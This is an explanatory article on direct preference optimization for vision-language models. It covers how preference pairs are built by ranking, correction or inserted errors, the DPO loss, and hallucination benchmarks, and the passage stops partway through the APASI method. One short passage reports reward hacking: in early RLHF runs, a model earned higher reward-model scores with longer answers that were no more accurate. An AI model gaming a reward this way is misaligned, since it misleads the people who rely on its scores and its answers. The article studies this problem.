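# Direct Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models: How Preference Pairs Are Built and When They Misrepresent the Image

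## Preference optimization for models that read images

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to the same prompt, a chosen answer that a person or another model has marked as better and a rejected answer. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text-only models and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

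Researchers soon applied DPO to vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text. They usually aimed to reduce hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a photograph of a parked motorcycle with no rider. When asked the gender of the person riding it, the vision-language model LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version of LLaVA with additional training data answered that the rider was a man.

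A preference pair for this photograph could contrast the correct answer, that no one is riding the motorcycle, with either of the wrong ones. Training on many such pairs may teach the model to use the picture, or only to favor sentences of a certain kind whatever the picture shows. Much of the research on DPO for vision-language models is about telling these two outcomes apart and building pairs that make the first more likely.

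### How an image becomes tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A vision-language model converts the image into vectors of the same length, so that the language model can process the image and text together.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA by connecting a vision encoder to a language model with a single trainable matrix. The encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts the image into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v$. The matrix $W$ converts these into vectors $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, which have the same dimension as the word vectors of the language model, Vicuna. Vicuna receives the image vectors and the question in one sequence and writes the answer one token at a time.

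Many experiments on DPO with images use the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA. According to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), a small two-layer network replaces LLaVA's single matrix, and the encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts each image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, which gives the 576 image tokens that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports for this model. A short question adds perhaps a dozen text tokens. Newer models mostly change quantities such as the number of image tokens. LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five views of an image separately, for at most 2,880 tokens. In another model family, the successor of InternVL2.5 keeps the same chain of encoder, small connecting network and language model, according to *Script* (2025).

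The probability that the model gives to a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid m, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $m$ the image, $q$ the question and $y$ the answer. The answer has $T$ tokens; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Each factor depends on the image, the question and the earlier tokens, but the formula does not fix how much each one affects the probability.

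### Why an answer may follow language and not the picture

Vicuna had been trained only on text before Liu and colleagues added vision in two stages. They first trained only the matrix $W$ on 595,000 images with captions, then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. GPT-4 wrote those answers from captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, without access to the images. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) name the separate training of the language model as one cause of hallucination. They say the combined model tends to rely more on what it memorized from text, or on what the prompt suggests, than on the image.

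The most direct evidence for such habits is older than LLaVA. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied captioning systems whose text component was a small recurrent network. To find out where errors came from, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a photograph of a meal, a captioning system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The image-only model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The text-only model, given the caption up to its last word, had predicted "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". Captioning systems that hallucinated more also tended to make more errors of the kind the text-only model would make.

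Instruction-tuned vision-language models show a similar pattern. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4 on COCO, a collection of photographs with human-labelled objects of 80 types. Depending on the model, 42 to 55 percent of the objects it hallucinated in an image belonged to the ten most frequent types in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, 56 to 66 percent of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten types that most often appear alongside one.

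These counts are consistent with a habit learned from language, but they don't establish one. The counts would look much the same if the vision encoder mistook unclear shapes for common objects. The comparison by Rohrbach and colleagues separates the two explanations better, but it tested a generation of models that nobody now uses. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists several suspected causes: errors and lack of variety in the training data, attention to the image that fades as the answer gets longer, and information that the encoder loses before it reaches the language model. Preference training that leaves the encoder unchanged can do little about the information the encoder loses.

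Sun and colleagues identify another cause of hallucination in imitation itself. Whoever writes the training answers doesn't know which details the model can make out in the image. If the answers mention details the model can't perceive, it learns to guess. Cleaner examples did not solve the problem in their preliminary tests. They discarded between 30 and 70 percent of the LLaVA training data, based on an automatic judge's scores, and the hallucination results of a model trained on the remainder hardly changed. One explanation they offer is that imitation, unlike a preference pair, never shows the model one of its mistakes marked as a mistake.

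### From a comparison to the DPO loss

DPO starts from a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a question $q$ about an image $m$ has a reward $r(m,q,y)$, a single number for its quality. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ as

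$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid m,q) = \frac{e^{r(m,q,y_w)}}{e^{r(m,q,y_w)} + e^{r(m,q,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent. Only the difference counts. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and the whole derivation rests on this.

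Before DPO, the standard way to use such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Sun and colleagues did this for LLaVA with 10,000 human comparisons, which cost them about $3,000. The second step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(m,q,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,q)\big)$$

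averaged over the images and questions in the data. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that usually preserves the state before preference training. $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ is the average over answers that the model in training writes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\big)$ over those same answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

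The penalty matters because a reward model makes mistakes, and enough training against it will teach a language model to exploit them. In Sun and colleagues' first RLHF runs, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and the trained model earned higher scores with longer answers that were no more accurate.

The objective has an exact solution. For a fixed image and question, the model that maximizes it is

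$$\pi^*(y \mid m,q) = \frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\, e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}$$

with

$$Z(m,q) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\, e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, it helps to rewrite the objective by substituting $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z(m,q) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi_\theta$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$. The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The divisor $Z(m,q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice.

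Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} + \beta \log Z(m,q)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in an ordinary pair belong to the same image and the same question, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(m,q)$, and it cancels. (If the two items of a pair carry different images, the two terms differ and the cancellation fails.)

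What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until the observed preferences become as probable as possible. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, write the resulting loss with the image included:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}\right)$$

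Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, $\hat r(m,q,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. Training requires only a fixed file of pairs, with no separate reward model or newly sampled answers.

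The term $\beta \log Z(m,q)$ can be left out when the input stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the input. An implicit reward is therefore meaningful for comparing answers to one question about one image, but not as an absolute value.

### A worked example, and what the gradient does

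Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in *MDPO* for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the smaller Bunny-v1.0-3B. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

Suppose that after some training the log ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss is $-\log 0.622$, or about 0.474.

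The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so values of −10 and −15 would give the same margin and the same loss, even though both answers would have become far less probable.

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_l) - \hat r(m,q,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)\Big]$$

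where $\nabla_\theta$ collects the rates of change with respect to each parameter. A training step moves against this gradient. The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front of it, $\sigma$ of the negative margin, is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the pair pushes.

| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
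| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model still ranks incorrectly has a weight near 1. As the margin grows, the weight falls towards 0 and the pair stops influencing the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, training could make a language model's output degenerate.

The same weight can be a problem for vision-language models because the margin can grow for any reason that separates the two answers, including their wording. If wording alone brings a pair to a margin of 5, the pair has almost no further effect on training, even though the image played no part.

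### How researchers measure hallucination

Rohrbach and colleagues defined CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects a caption names with human annotations of the image. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is the share of named objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is the share of captions that name at least one absent object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses both scores to evaluate detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

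*RLHF-V* (2023) uses Object HalBench to test detailed image descriptions. The benchmark gives CHAIR scores for whole answers and for individual objects. The version in *MDPO* has 300 instances and eight differently worded prompts.

AMBER, by Wang and colleagues, has 1,004 images and two parts. The first scores free descriptions on four metrics: a variant of CHAIR, the share of annotated objects that the description covers, the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object, and how often the model names absent objects that annotators had listed as tempting guesses. The second consists of yes/no questions about whether objects are present, what attributes they have, and whether two objects touch.

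MMHal-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions, each about one image, chosen because an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model hallucinated on them. GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the image. It compares each answer with a human-written one and a list of the image's contents. Later papers report a score from 0 to 6 and the share of answers that contain hallucinations.

POPE, by Li and colleagues, consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects, or from objects that usually appear with those in the image. A common version, described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), has 27,000 questions about 1,500 images, 500 from each of three datasets.

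Wang and colleagues report in *MDPO* that, before any preference training, LLaVA-1.5-7B named an absent object in 54.7 percent of its Object HalBench answers and 34.7 percent of its AMBER descriptions. On MMHal-Bench, it scored 2.19 and hallucinated in 57 percent of its answers. They report a CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of 15.9 percent on Object HalBench but quote 25.2 percent from other researchers for the same model and benchmark. Because scores can differ this much before preference training, comparing them across papers is unreliable. A model's score after preference training is best compared with its score before that training in the same paper.

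## Pairs built by comparing or correcting model answers

The DPO loss takes the labels in a preference pair as given, so whether the chosen answer fits the image better than the rejected one depends on how the pair was built. The most important factor is whether the person or model that chose between the two answers had looked at the image.

### The parts of a preference dataset

Every preference pair consists of an image, a question and two answers whose labels come from a judge, which can be a person, another model or a numerical score. In a review of several published datasets, Amirloo and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing the labels. In ranking, one or more models write several answers to the same question, and the judge decides which is better. In construction, a person or model makes one answer from the other, either by correcting a flawed answer to get the chosen one or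 by writing errors into a good answer to get the rejected one, as in the POVID dataset.

The distinction matters because DPO learns from everything that separates the two answers. *RLHF-V* splits the difference $Y$ between them into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the part people care about, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is the shallow features that happen to correlate with preferred answers in the data, such as more frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. A model that fits $Y_s$ learns to exploit these shallow features, while $Y_n$ only makes learning take more time and resources. Two answers from different models usually differ in all three respects. A corrected answer can keep most of the original wording, leaving little of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$.

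### Judges that see the image

The simplest case of ranking is the LLaVA-RLHF data, a set of 10,000 human comparisons that Sun and colleagues collected. They set aside 10,000 conversations from LLaVA's training data and sampled new versions of the last answer from their own fine-tuned LLaVA model. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two of these answers, and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. If they saw no difference, they chose the one that was more helpful or less incorrect. Sun and colleagues used the comparisons for RLHF, but DPO can use the same format.

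Their instructions also tell workers to pick the answer that hallucinates less when both do. This is a weakness of all ranking. Suppose the model describes the rider of the parked motorcycle once as a woman and once as a man. Neither answer is better, yet the second question calls for a choice, and whichever answer the worker picks becomes the chosen one. Even a sensible choice between two wrong answers doesn't supply the right one. In *RLHF-V*'s example of a clock, preferring one flawed answer to another leaves the actual time unknown.

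Human comparisons are also slow to collect. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4V instead, then OpenAI's model for images and text. Their dataset, VLFeedback, has 80,258 instructions from nine existing datasets, paired with roughly 65,000 images that include documents and medical scans. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of twelve wrote one answer each. The pool included LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V itself. GPT-4V was given the image, the instruction and the answers, and it rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations, with a written reason for each rating. Li and colleagues averaged the three ratings. Any two answers with different averages form a preference pair, so one instruction can produce up to six pairs.

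Averaging GPT-4V's ratings for helpfulness, ethics and faithfulness to the image gives faithfulness a third of the weight, so the chosen answer can be the one GPT-4V rated less faithful. For example, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 5 for ethics and 3 for faithfulness averages 4.33 and beats an answer rated 2, 5 and 5, which averages 4. The ratings may also not be independent. Helpfulness and faithfulness scores had nearly the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suspect that an answer's helpfulness influenced its faithfulness rating.

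To check GPT-4V against people, Li and colleagues had three annotators judge 100 randomly drawn comparisons under the same guidelines. On average, the annotators agreed with GPT-4V 83.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. With only 100 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 90 percent. The annotators judged overall quality, so the figure doesn't show how well GPT-4V detects hallucinations. Without a figure for how often the annotators agreed with one another, it is hard to know how many disagreements were mistakes by GPT-4V and how many were close calls.

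Some were plainly mistakes. One VLFeedback pair has this content:

- **Question:** whether a white-framed analog clock hangs on the wall.
- **Chosen answer:** there is no such clock.
- **Rejected answer:** yes, there is one, on the wall to the right.

GPT-4V gave the first answer 5 out of 5 for faithfulness and the second answer 1. All the human annotators found that the clock was there. In another pair, the question asks for the main objects in a picture of cattle in a barn. The rejected answer names a cow and a calf in one sentence. The chosen answer is long and rambling, calls the picture black and white, and mentions tags on the cows' ears. GPT-4V flagged the black-and-white error but still rated the long answer higher because it detected no calf. The annotators considered the ear tags a hallucination and the writing poor.

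GPT-4V also judged its own answers, giving them an average faithfulness score of 4.59. The next best model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, averaged 3.63. GPT-4V may well have been the most accurate model in the pool, though the human evaluation in *RLHF-V* found hallucinations in 45.9 percent of its answers to 146 prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favor detailed answers and answers that resemble its own. If it does, its style becomes a text-only cue, which predicts the chosen answer without the image.

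Wrong labels can affect training more than their number suggests. Suppose the correctly labelled pairs teach the model to use the picture better, so that it favors the true answer about the clock more strongly than the reference model did. The mislabelled clock pair then has a negative margin, so the loss gives it more weight than the correctly labelled pairs, even though the model's preference is correct.

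### Scores in place of a judge

Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-DPO*, ranked captions with CLIP to avoid the cost of GPT-4V and its coarse five-point ratings. CLIP converts an image and a text into one vector each and scores how well they match by how close the vectors' directions are. This score is continuous, so it can order captions that a five-point scale would leave tied.

Ouali and colleagues started with about 2.9 million images from existing training sets. Small vision-language models of the MobileVLM-v2 family described each image in response to five prompts, and a large CLIP model scored every caption against its image. The researchers discarded captions with low scores, and also long captions, because CLIP had been trained mainly on short texts. For each image, they then considered pairs of remaining captions that were similar in length and whose scores differed by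 more than a set threshold, such as 2 points, and kept the pair with the largest difference. This produced 700,000 caption pairs.

In one pair, the chosen caption is "A man in orange shirt kicking a soccer ball" and the rejected caption is "A group of people kicking a soccer ball". In another, the chosen caption mentions an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, and the rejected one a laptop and a desktop computer on a desk. Both could be true of the same picture. A higher score means that one caption matches the image better, so the rejected caption may contain no error. Both captions can also be wrong, since the filters only require a minimum similarity.

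The dataset has a further 50,000 pairs of answers to questions. A variant of Mistral 7B wrote the questions from the image captions alone, giving each a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one. CLIP then scored the questions and correct answers against the image. The incorrect answers were not checked, so one could be true if the caption had left out a detail. These pairs are constructed, although the dataset as a whole relies on ranking.

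Ouali and colleagues tested how reliably CLIP tells true captions from false ones. They took 1,000 detailed captions and had GPT-4 write three false versions of each: one with an added object, one with a changed attribute and one with a changed relation between objects. They kept the 256 false captions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a higher probability than the true ones. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83 percent of the cases with an added object, but in as few as 59 percent for the other kinds of error. The test is deliberately hard, and the required gap in CLIP scores should remove many doubtful pairs from the dataset. Still, 59 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that pairs about attributes or relations are much less trustworthy than pairs about objects.

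The choice of CLIP model matters too. On AMBER's combined score, where higher is better, MobileVLM-v2 1.7B rose from 81.4 to 85.3 after training on pairs ranked by the large CLIP model. When a smaller CLIP model ranked the pairs, the score fell from 81.4 to 79.8.

Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung (2024), in *Synth-Align*, use a score that doesn't depend on the image at all. Their method, also known as PDS-DPO, produces 9,000 pairs about generated pictures:

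1. GPT-4 writes descriptions of scenes on ten topics, such as transport and weather.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion draws four pictures for each description, with different settings for how closely to follow the text.
3. ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings of generated images, picks the best picture.
4. GPT-4o turns the description into a question.
5. Open vision-language models from the LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL families look at the picture and write four answers.
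6. A reward model, Llama-3-8B-ArmoRM, scores the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

ArmoRM is a text-only model, and Wijaya and colleagues write its score as $R_{\text{resp}}(y)$, a function of the answer $y$ alone. ImageReward compares the picture with the description, and the answering models receive the picture, but no step compares an answer with the picture. One of their questions is how the flowing lines and blue-green glaze of a ceramic vase imitate ocean waves. The chosen answer explains the effect of the lines and colors, and the rejected answer makes much the same points with more repetition and general praise of the vase. Wijaya and colleagues describe the faults of their rejected answers as redundancy, speculation and lack of precision. This pair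 may teach a useful preference for clear writing, but it has little to do with what the picture shows. The question itself describes the vase, so a text-only model could have written either answer. If Stable Diffusion had left out the glaze and the picture had still passed ImageReward, ArmoRM could not have detected the error.

Wijaya and colleagues report considerable overlap between their reward models and image-text measures such as CLIP. In ranking answers, they can overlap only to the extent that accurate answers also happen to read better.

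### Correcting one answer to get the other

With correction, the judge doesn't have to choose between two wrong answers, because the judge must supply a right one. For *RLHF-V*, human annotators looked at each image and rewrote the hallucinated parts of a model's answer. The corrected version became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. The first dataset had 1,400 prompts, answered by Muffin, a vision-language model whose language component has 13 billion parameters. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions, 17 percent numbers and 10 percent attributes. The rest concerned actions and other things. According to Amirloo and colleagues, a later release has 5,700 pairs and draws on more varied images and models.

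Since most of the words stay the same, the corrected segments are a small part of each answer. *RLHF-V* therefore changes the loss, in a variant of DPO called dense direct preference optimization. In place of the log probability of an answer, it uses

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log \pi(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log \pi(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the set of tokens in segments that the annotator changed. The weight $\gamma$ is 5. The divisor $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ keeps the length of an answer from affecting its score. In an answer of 80 tokens with 10 in changed segments, those 10 tokens make up 12.5 percent of the terms in ordinary DPO. With the extra weight their share is 50 out of 120, or about 42 percent.

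The measured benefit of the extra weight was small. Human evaluators found hallucinations in 55.5 percent of answers from a Muffin model trained with the weighted loss, compared with 57.5 percent after ordinary DPO on the same data. That is a difference of three answers on a test of 146 prompts. With the weighting, the model made fewer errors about positions but more errors about numbers.

When a human annotator corrects a model's answer, any error the annotator misses stays in both the original and the corrected version. This is less harmful than ranking the answers wrongly, because the error adds little to the difference between them, but the chosen answer still contains a hallucination.

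*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents HA-DPO, which replaces the annotator with GPT-4. GPT-4 receives text about the image but not the image itself. The images come from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs in which people have marked and described an average of 21 objects per image, along with their attributes and relations. Zhao and colleagues selected 2,000 images, leaving out those with too many or too few objects or with insufficient annotations. A vision-language model described each image in detail. GPT-4 then received the description and all the image's annotations, flagged statements as hallucinated and wrote a corrected version.

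At this point the rejected answers were in the words of the vision-language model and the corrections partly in the words of GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO on such pairs lost its fluency and eventually repeated the same word or sentence. They attribute this to the difference in style, which training can pick up more easily than the difference in accuracy. So they had GPT-4 rewrite both answers, while keeping the errors in the rejected one. Three rewrites per image gave 6,000 pairs of descriptions. GPT-4 also turned descriptions into questions with a right and a wrong answer, which added about 10,000 pairs. The rewriting removes one cue that training could pick up from the text alone, but the rejected answers are no longer in the model's own words.

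The larger risk lies in the annotations. Even 21 objects don't exhaust a photograph. If a description correctly mentions a lamp that nobody annotated, GPT-4 may treat the lamp as a hallucination, and the pair then teaches the model to leave out something that is there. Zhao and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 misjudges sentences when they used it for a related purpose, evaluating the descriptions of trained models. They checked its verdicts on about 250 sentences that MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP had written about 20 Visual Genome images:

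| GPT-4's information | Flagged sentences that were hallucinated | Hallucinated sentences that GPT-4 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome annotations | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Annotations plus facts added by hand | 97.8% | 92.3% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors in the first row to gaps in the annotations, and the improvement in the second row supports this explanation. The training pairs relied on annotations without the added facts, so the first row applies to them, although selecting well-annotated images should have helped. About one in nine flagged sentences was correct. GPT-4 judged roughly 88 percent of sentences correctly, and the test descriptions averaged about four sentences. If its errors were independent, about four in ten descriptions would contain at least one misjudged sentence.

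A newer dataset replaces the human annotations with a caption. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) built pairs for 21,400 images and questions from public collections such as COCO and TextVQA. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, writes a detailed caption of the image. The model to be trained writes several answers to the question. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, compares the answers with the caption and sorts their claims by whether they agree or conflict with it. It then writes the chosen answer from the claims that agree and the rejected answer from those that conflict.

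Earlier pipelines turned each claim into a question and verified it separately. SymMPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, skips this step to save computation. Instead, DeepSeek-V3 checks the claims against a single caption from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. If the caption misdescribes the image, a true claim can end up in the rejected answer and a false one in the chosen answer. If the caption omits a detail, DeepSeek-V3 has nothing to check a claim about that detail against. HA-DPO shares this limitation, but SymMPO's source of facts is itself a model that can hallucinate.

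The datasets differ widely in size and in what their labels rest on:

| Dataset | Size | Origin of the answers | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 comparisons | A LLaVA model | People who saw the image |
| VLFeedback | 80,258 instructions, four answers each | 12 models | GPT-4V, which saw the image |
| CLIP-DPO | 750,000 pairs | MobileVLM-v2; Mistral 7B for 50,000 pairs | Similarity between image and text; for 50,000 pairs, captions |
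| PDS-DPO | 9,000 pairs | Several open models | A reward model that read only text |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 pairs, later 5,700 | Muffin, later several models | People who saw the image |
| HA-DPO | About 16,000 pairs | A vision-language model, then GPT-4 | GPT-4, which read human annotations |
| SymMPO | 21,400 images with questions | The model in training, then DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, which read a model's caption |

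## Pairs built by inserting errors into a correct answer

Text corruption inserts errors into a copy of an answer that researchers accept as correct, and the altered copy becomes the rejected answer. Inventing errors takes less effort than correcting a model's answer, which requires an annotator to find every mistake. A language model can also insert errors into many thousands of answers. The labels are right only if the accepted answer is true of the image and the inserted statements are false.

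### POVID's first stage

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, designed POVID to avoid ranking two wrong answers. They took the chosen answers from existing training data and used AI models only to produce the rejected ones. The first stage alters text, and a later stage also uses images with added noise. The first stage has four steps:

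1. The researchers drew 17,000 items at random from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the questions and answers that LLaVA's developers had used to train it. The items include image descriptions, simple questions and reasoning questions.
2. They kept the existing answer as the chosen one.
3. They gave GPT-4V the image, the question and the answer, and asked for an incorrect version of the answer.
4. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the pairs with DPO for three epochs, or passes through the data.

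For descriptions, GPT-4V had to keep the main meaning of the original but introduce errors about the image. The instructions suggested adding objects that often appear in such scenes but are absent from the image, misstating the number of objects or the relations between them, or changing attributes such as color.

One of the pairs describes two men in a small boat. In the chosen answer, one man stands near the center while the other sits and rows. The man wearing a headscarf is watching a television on the boat, and there are other boats in the background. In the rejected answer, written by GPT-4V, the men have fishing poles, which suit a boat trip but are not in the picture. The standing man is now sitting and fishing, and both men are watching the television. The sentence about the other boats is unchanged. The rejected answer also omits the headscarf, a difference unrelated to the inserted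 errors.

The procedure differs for reasoning questions. If the answer is short, GPT-4V changes it. If the question needs several steps of reasoning, GPT-4V first rewrites the existing answer as a reason followed by a result, and this version becomes the chosen answer. GPT-4V then inserts errors into the reason to make the rejected answer, and changes the result only if the false reason would lead to a different one. In one example, the question is whether a person is standing next to water. The chosen answer describes a lake at sunset and concludes yes. The rejected answer describes an ice field and concludes that the person is next to snow, not water.

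When an inserted error makes a reason false but doesn't affect the conclusion, the rejected answer still ends with a correct statement. DPO's preference labels apply to whole answers, so they can't mark the reason as false and the conclusion as true.

### Errors written without the image

GPT-4V had the image as input when it wrote POVID's errors. In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) instead used Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, and gave it only the question and the answer. Their prompt includes the instruction "Pretend that you can see the image." They told Vicuna to change details, for instance by adding objects or altering attributes, while keeping the new text "common in reality". They wanted errors that a model would be likely to learn from ordinary text.

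In the prompt's worked examples, three people become one person, a dog to the left of a boy becomes a cat, and a round wristwatch with a black strap becomes a rectangular one with a brown strap. In another example, a woman runs towards a car on a street without cars, so the altered description contradicts itself.

The chosen answers come from three existing datasets: 57,906 image descriptions by GPT-4V from ShareGPT-V, 55,445 answers about text-heavy images from LLaVAR, and 54,359 answers from LLaVA-Instruct. Vicuna produces some of the rejected answers by altering chosen ones, and LLaVA generates the others from image features with added noise. Pi and colleagues describe the chosen answers as well grounded in the images, but list the lack of a filter for low-quality data as a limitation.

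*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents APASI, a method that needs no existing answers because the model being trained writes both sides of the pair. The model first describes the image, and this description becomes the chosen answer. A program then extracts the objects from all the descriptions in the dataset and records how often any two appear together.

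To make the rejected answer, the program replaces about 20 percent of the sentences. LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions average 5.5 sentences, so this usually means one sentence. The program never selects the opening sentence, and it selects sentence $k$ of $L$ with a weight of

$$w_k = 1 + \frac{k-1}{L}$$

In a five-sentence description, the second sentence has a 20 percent chance of being replaced and the fifth has a 30 percent chance. Later sentences are more likely to be replaced because models hallucinate more towards the end of a description. When Lu and colleagues deleted the first sentence from LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 51.0 to 49.8 percent. Deleting the fifth sentence instead lowered it to 37.0 percent.

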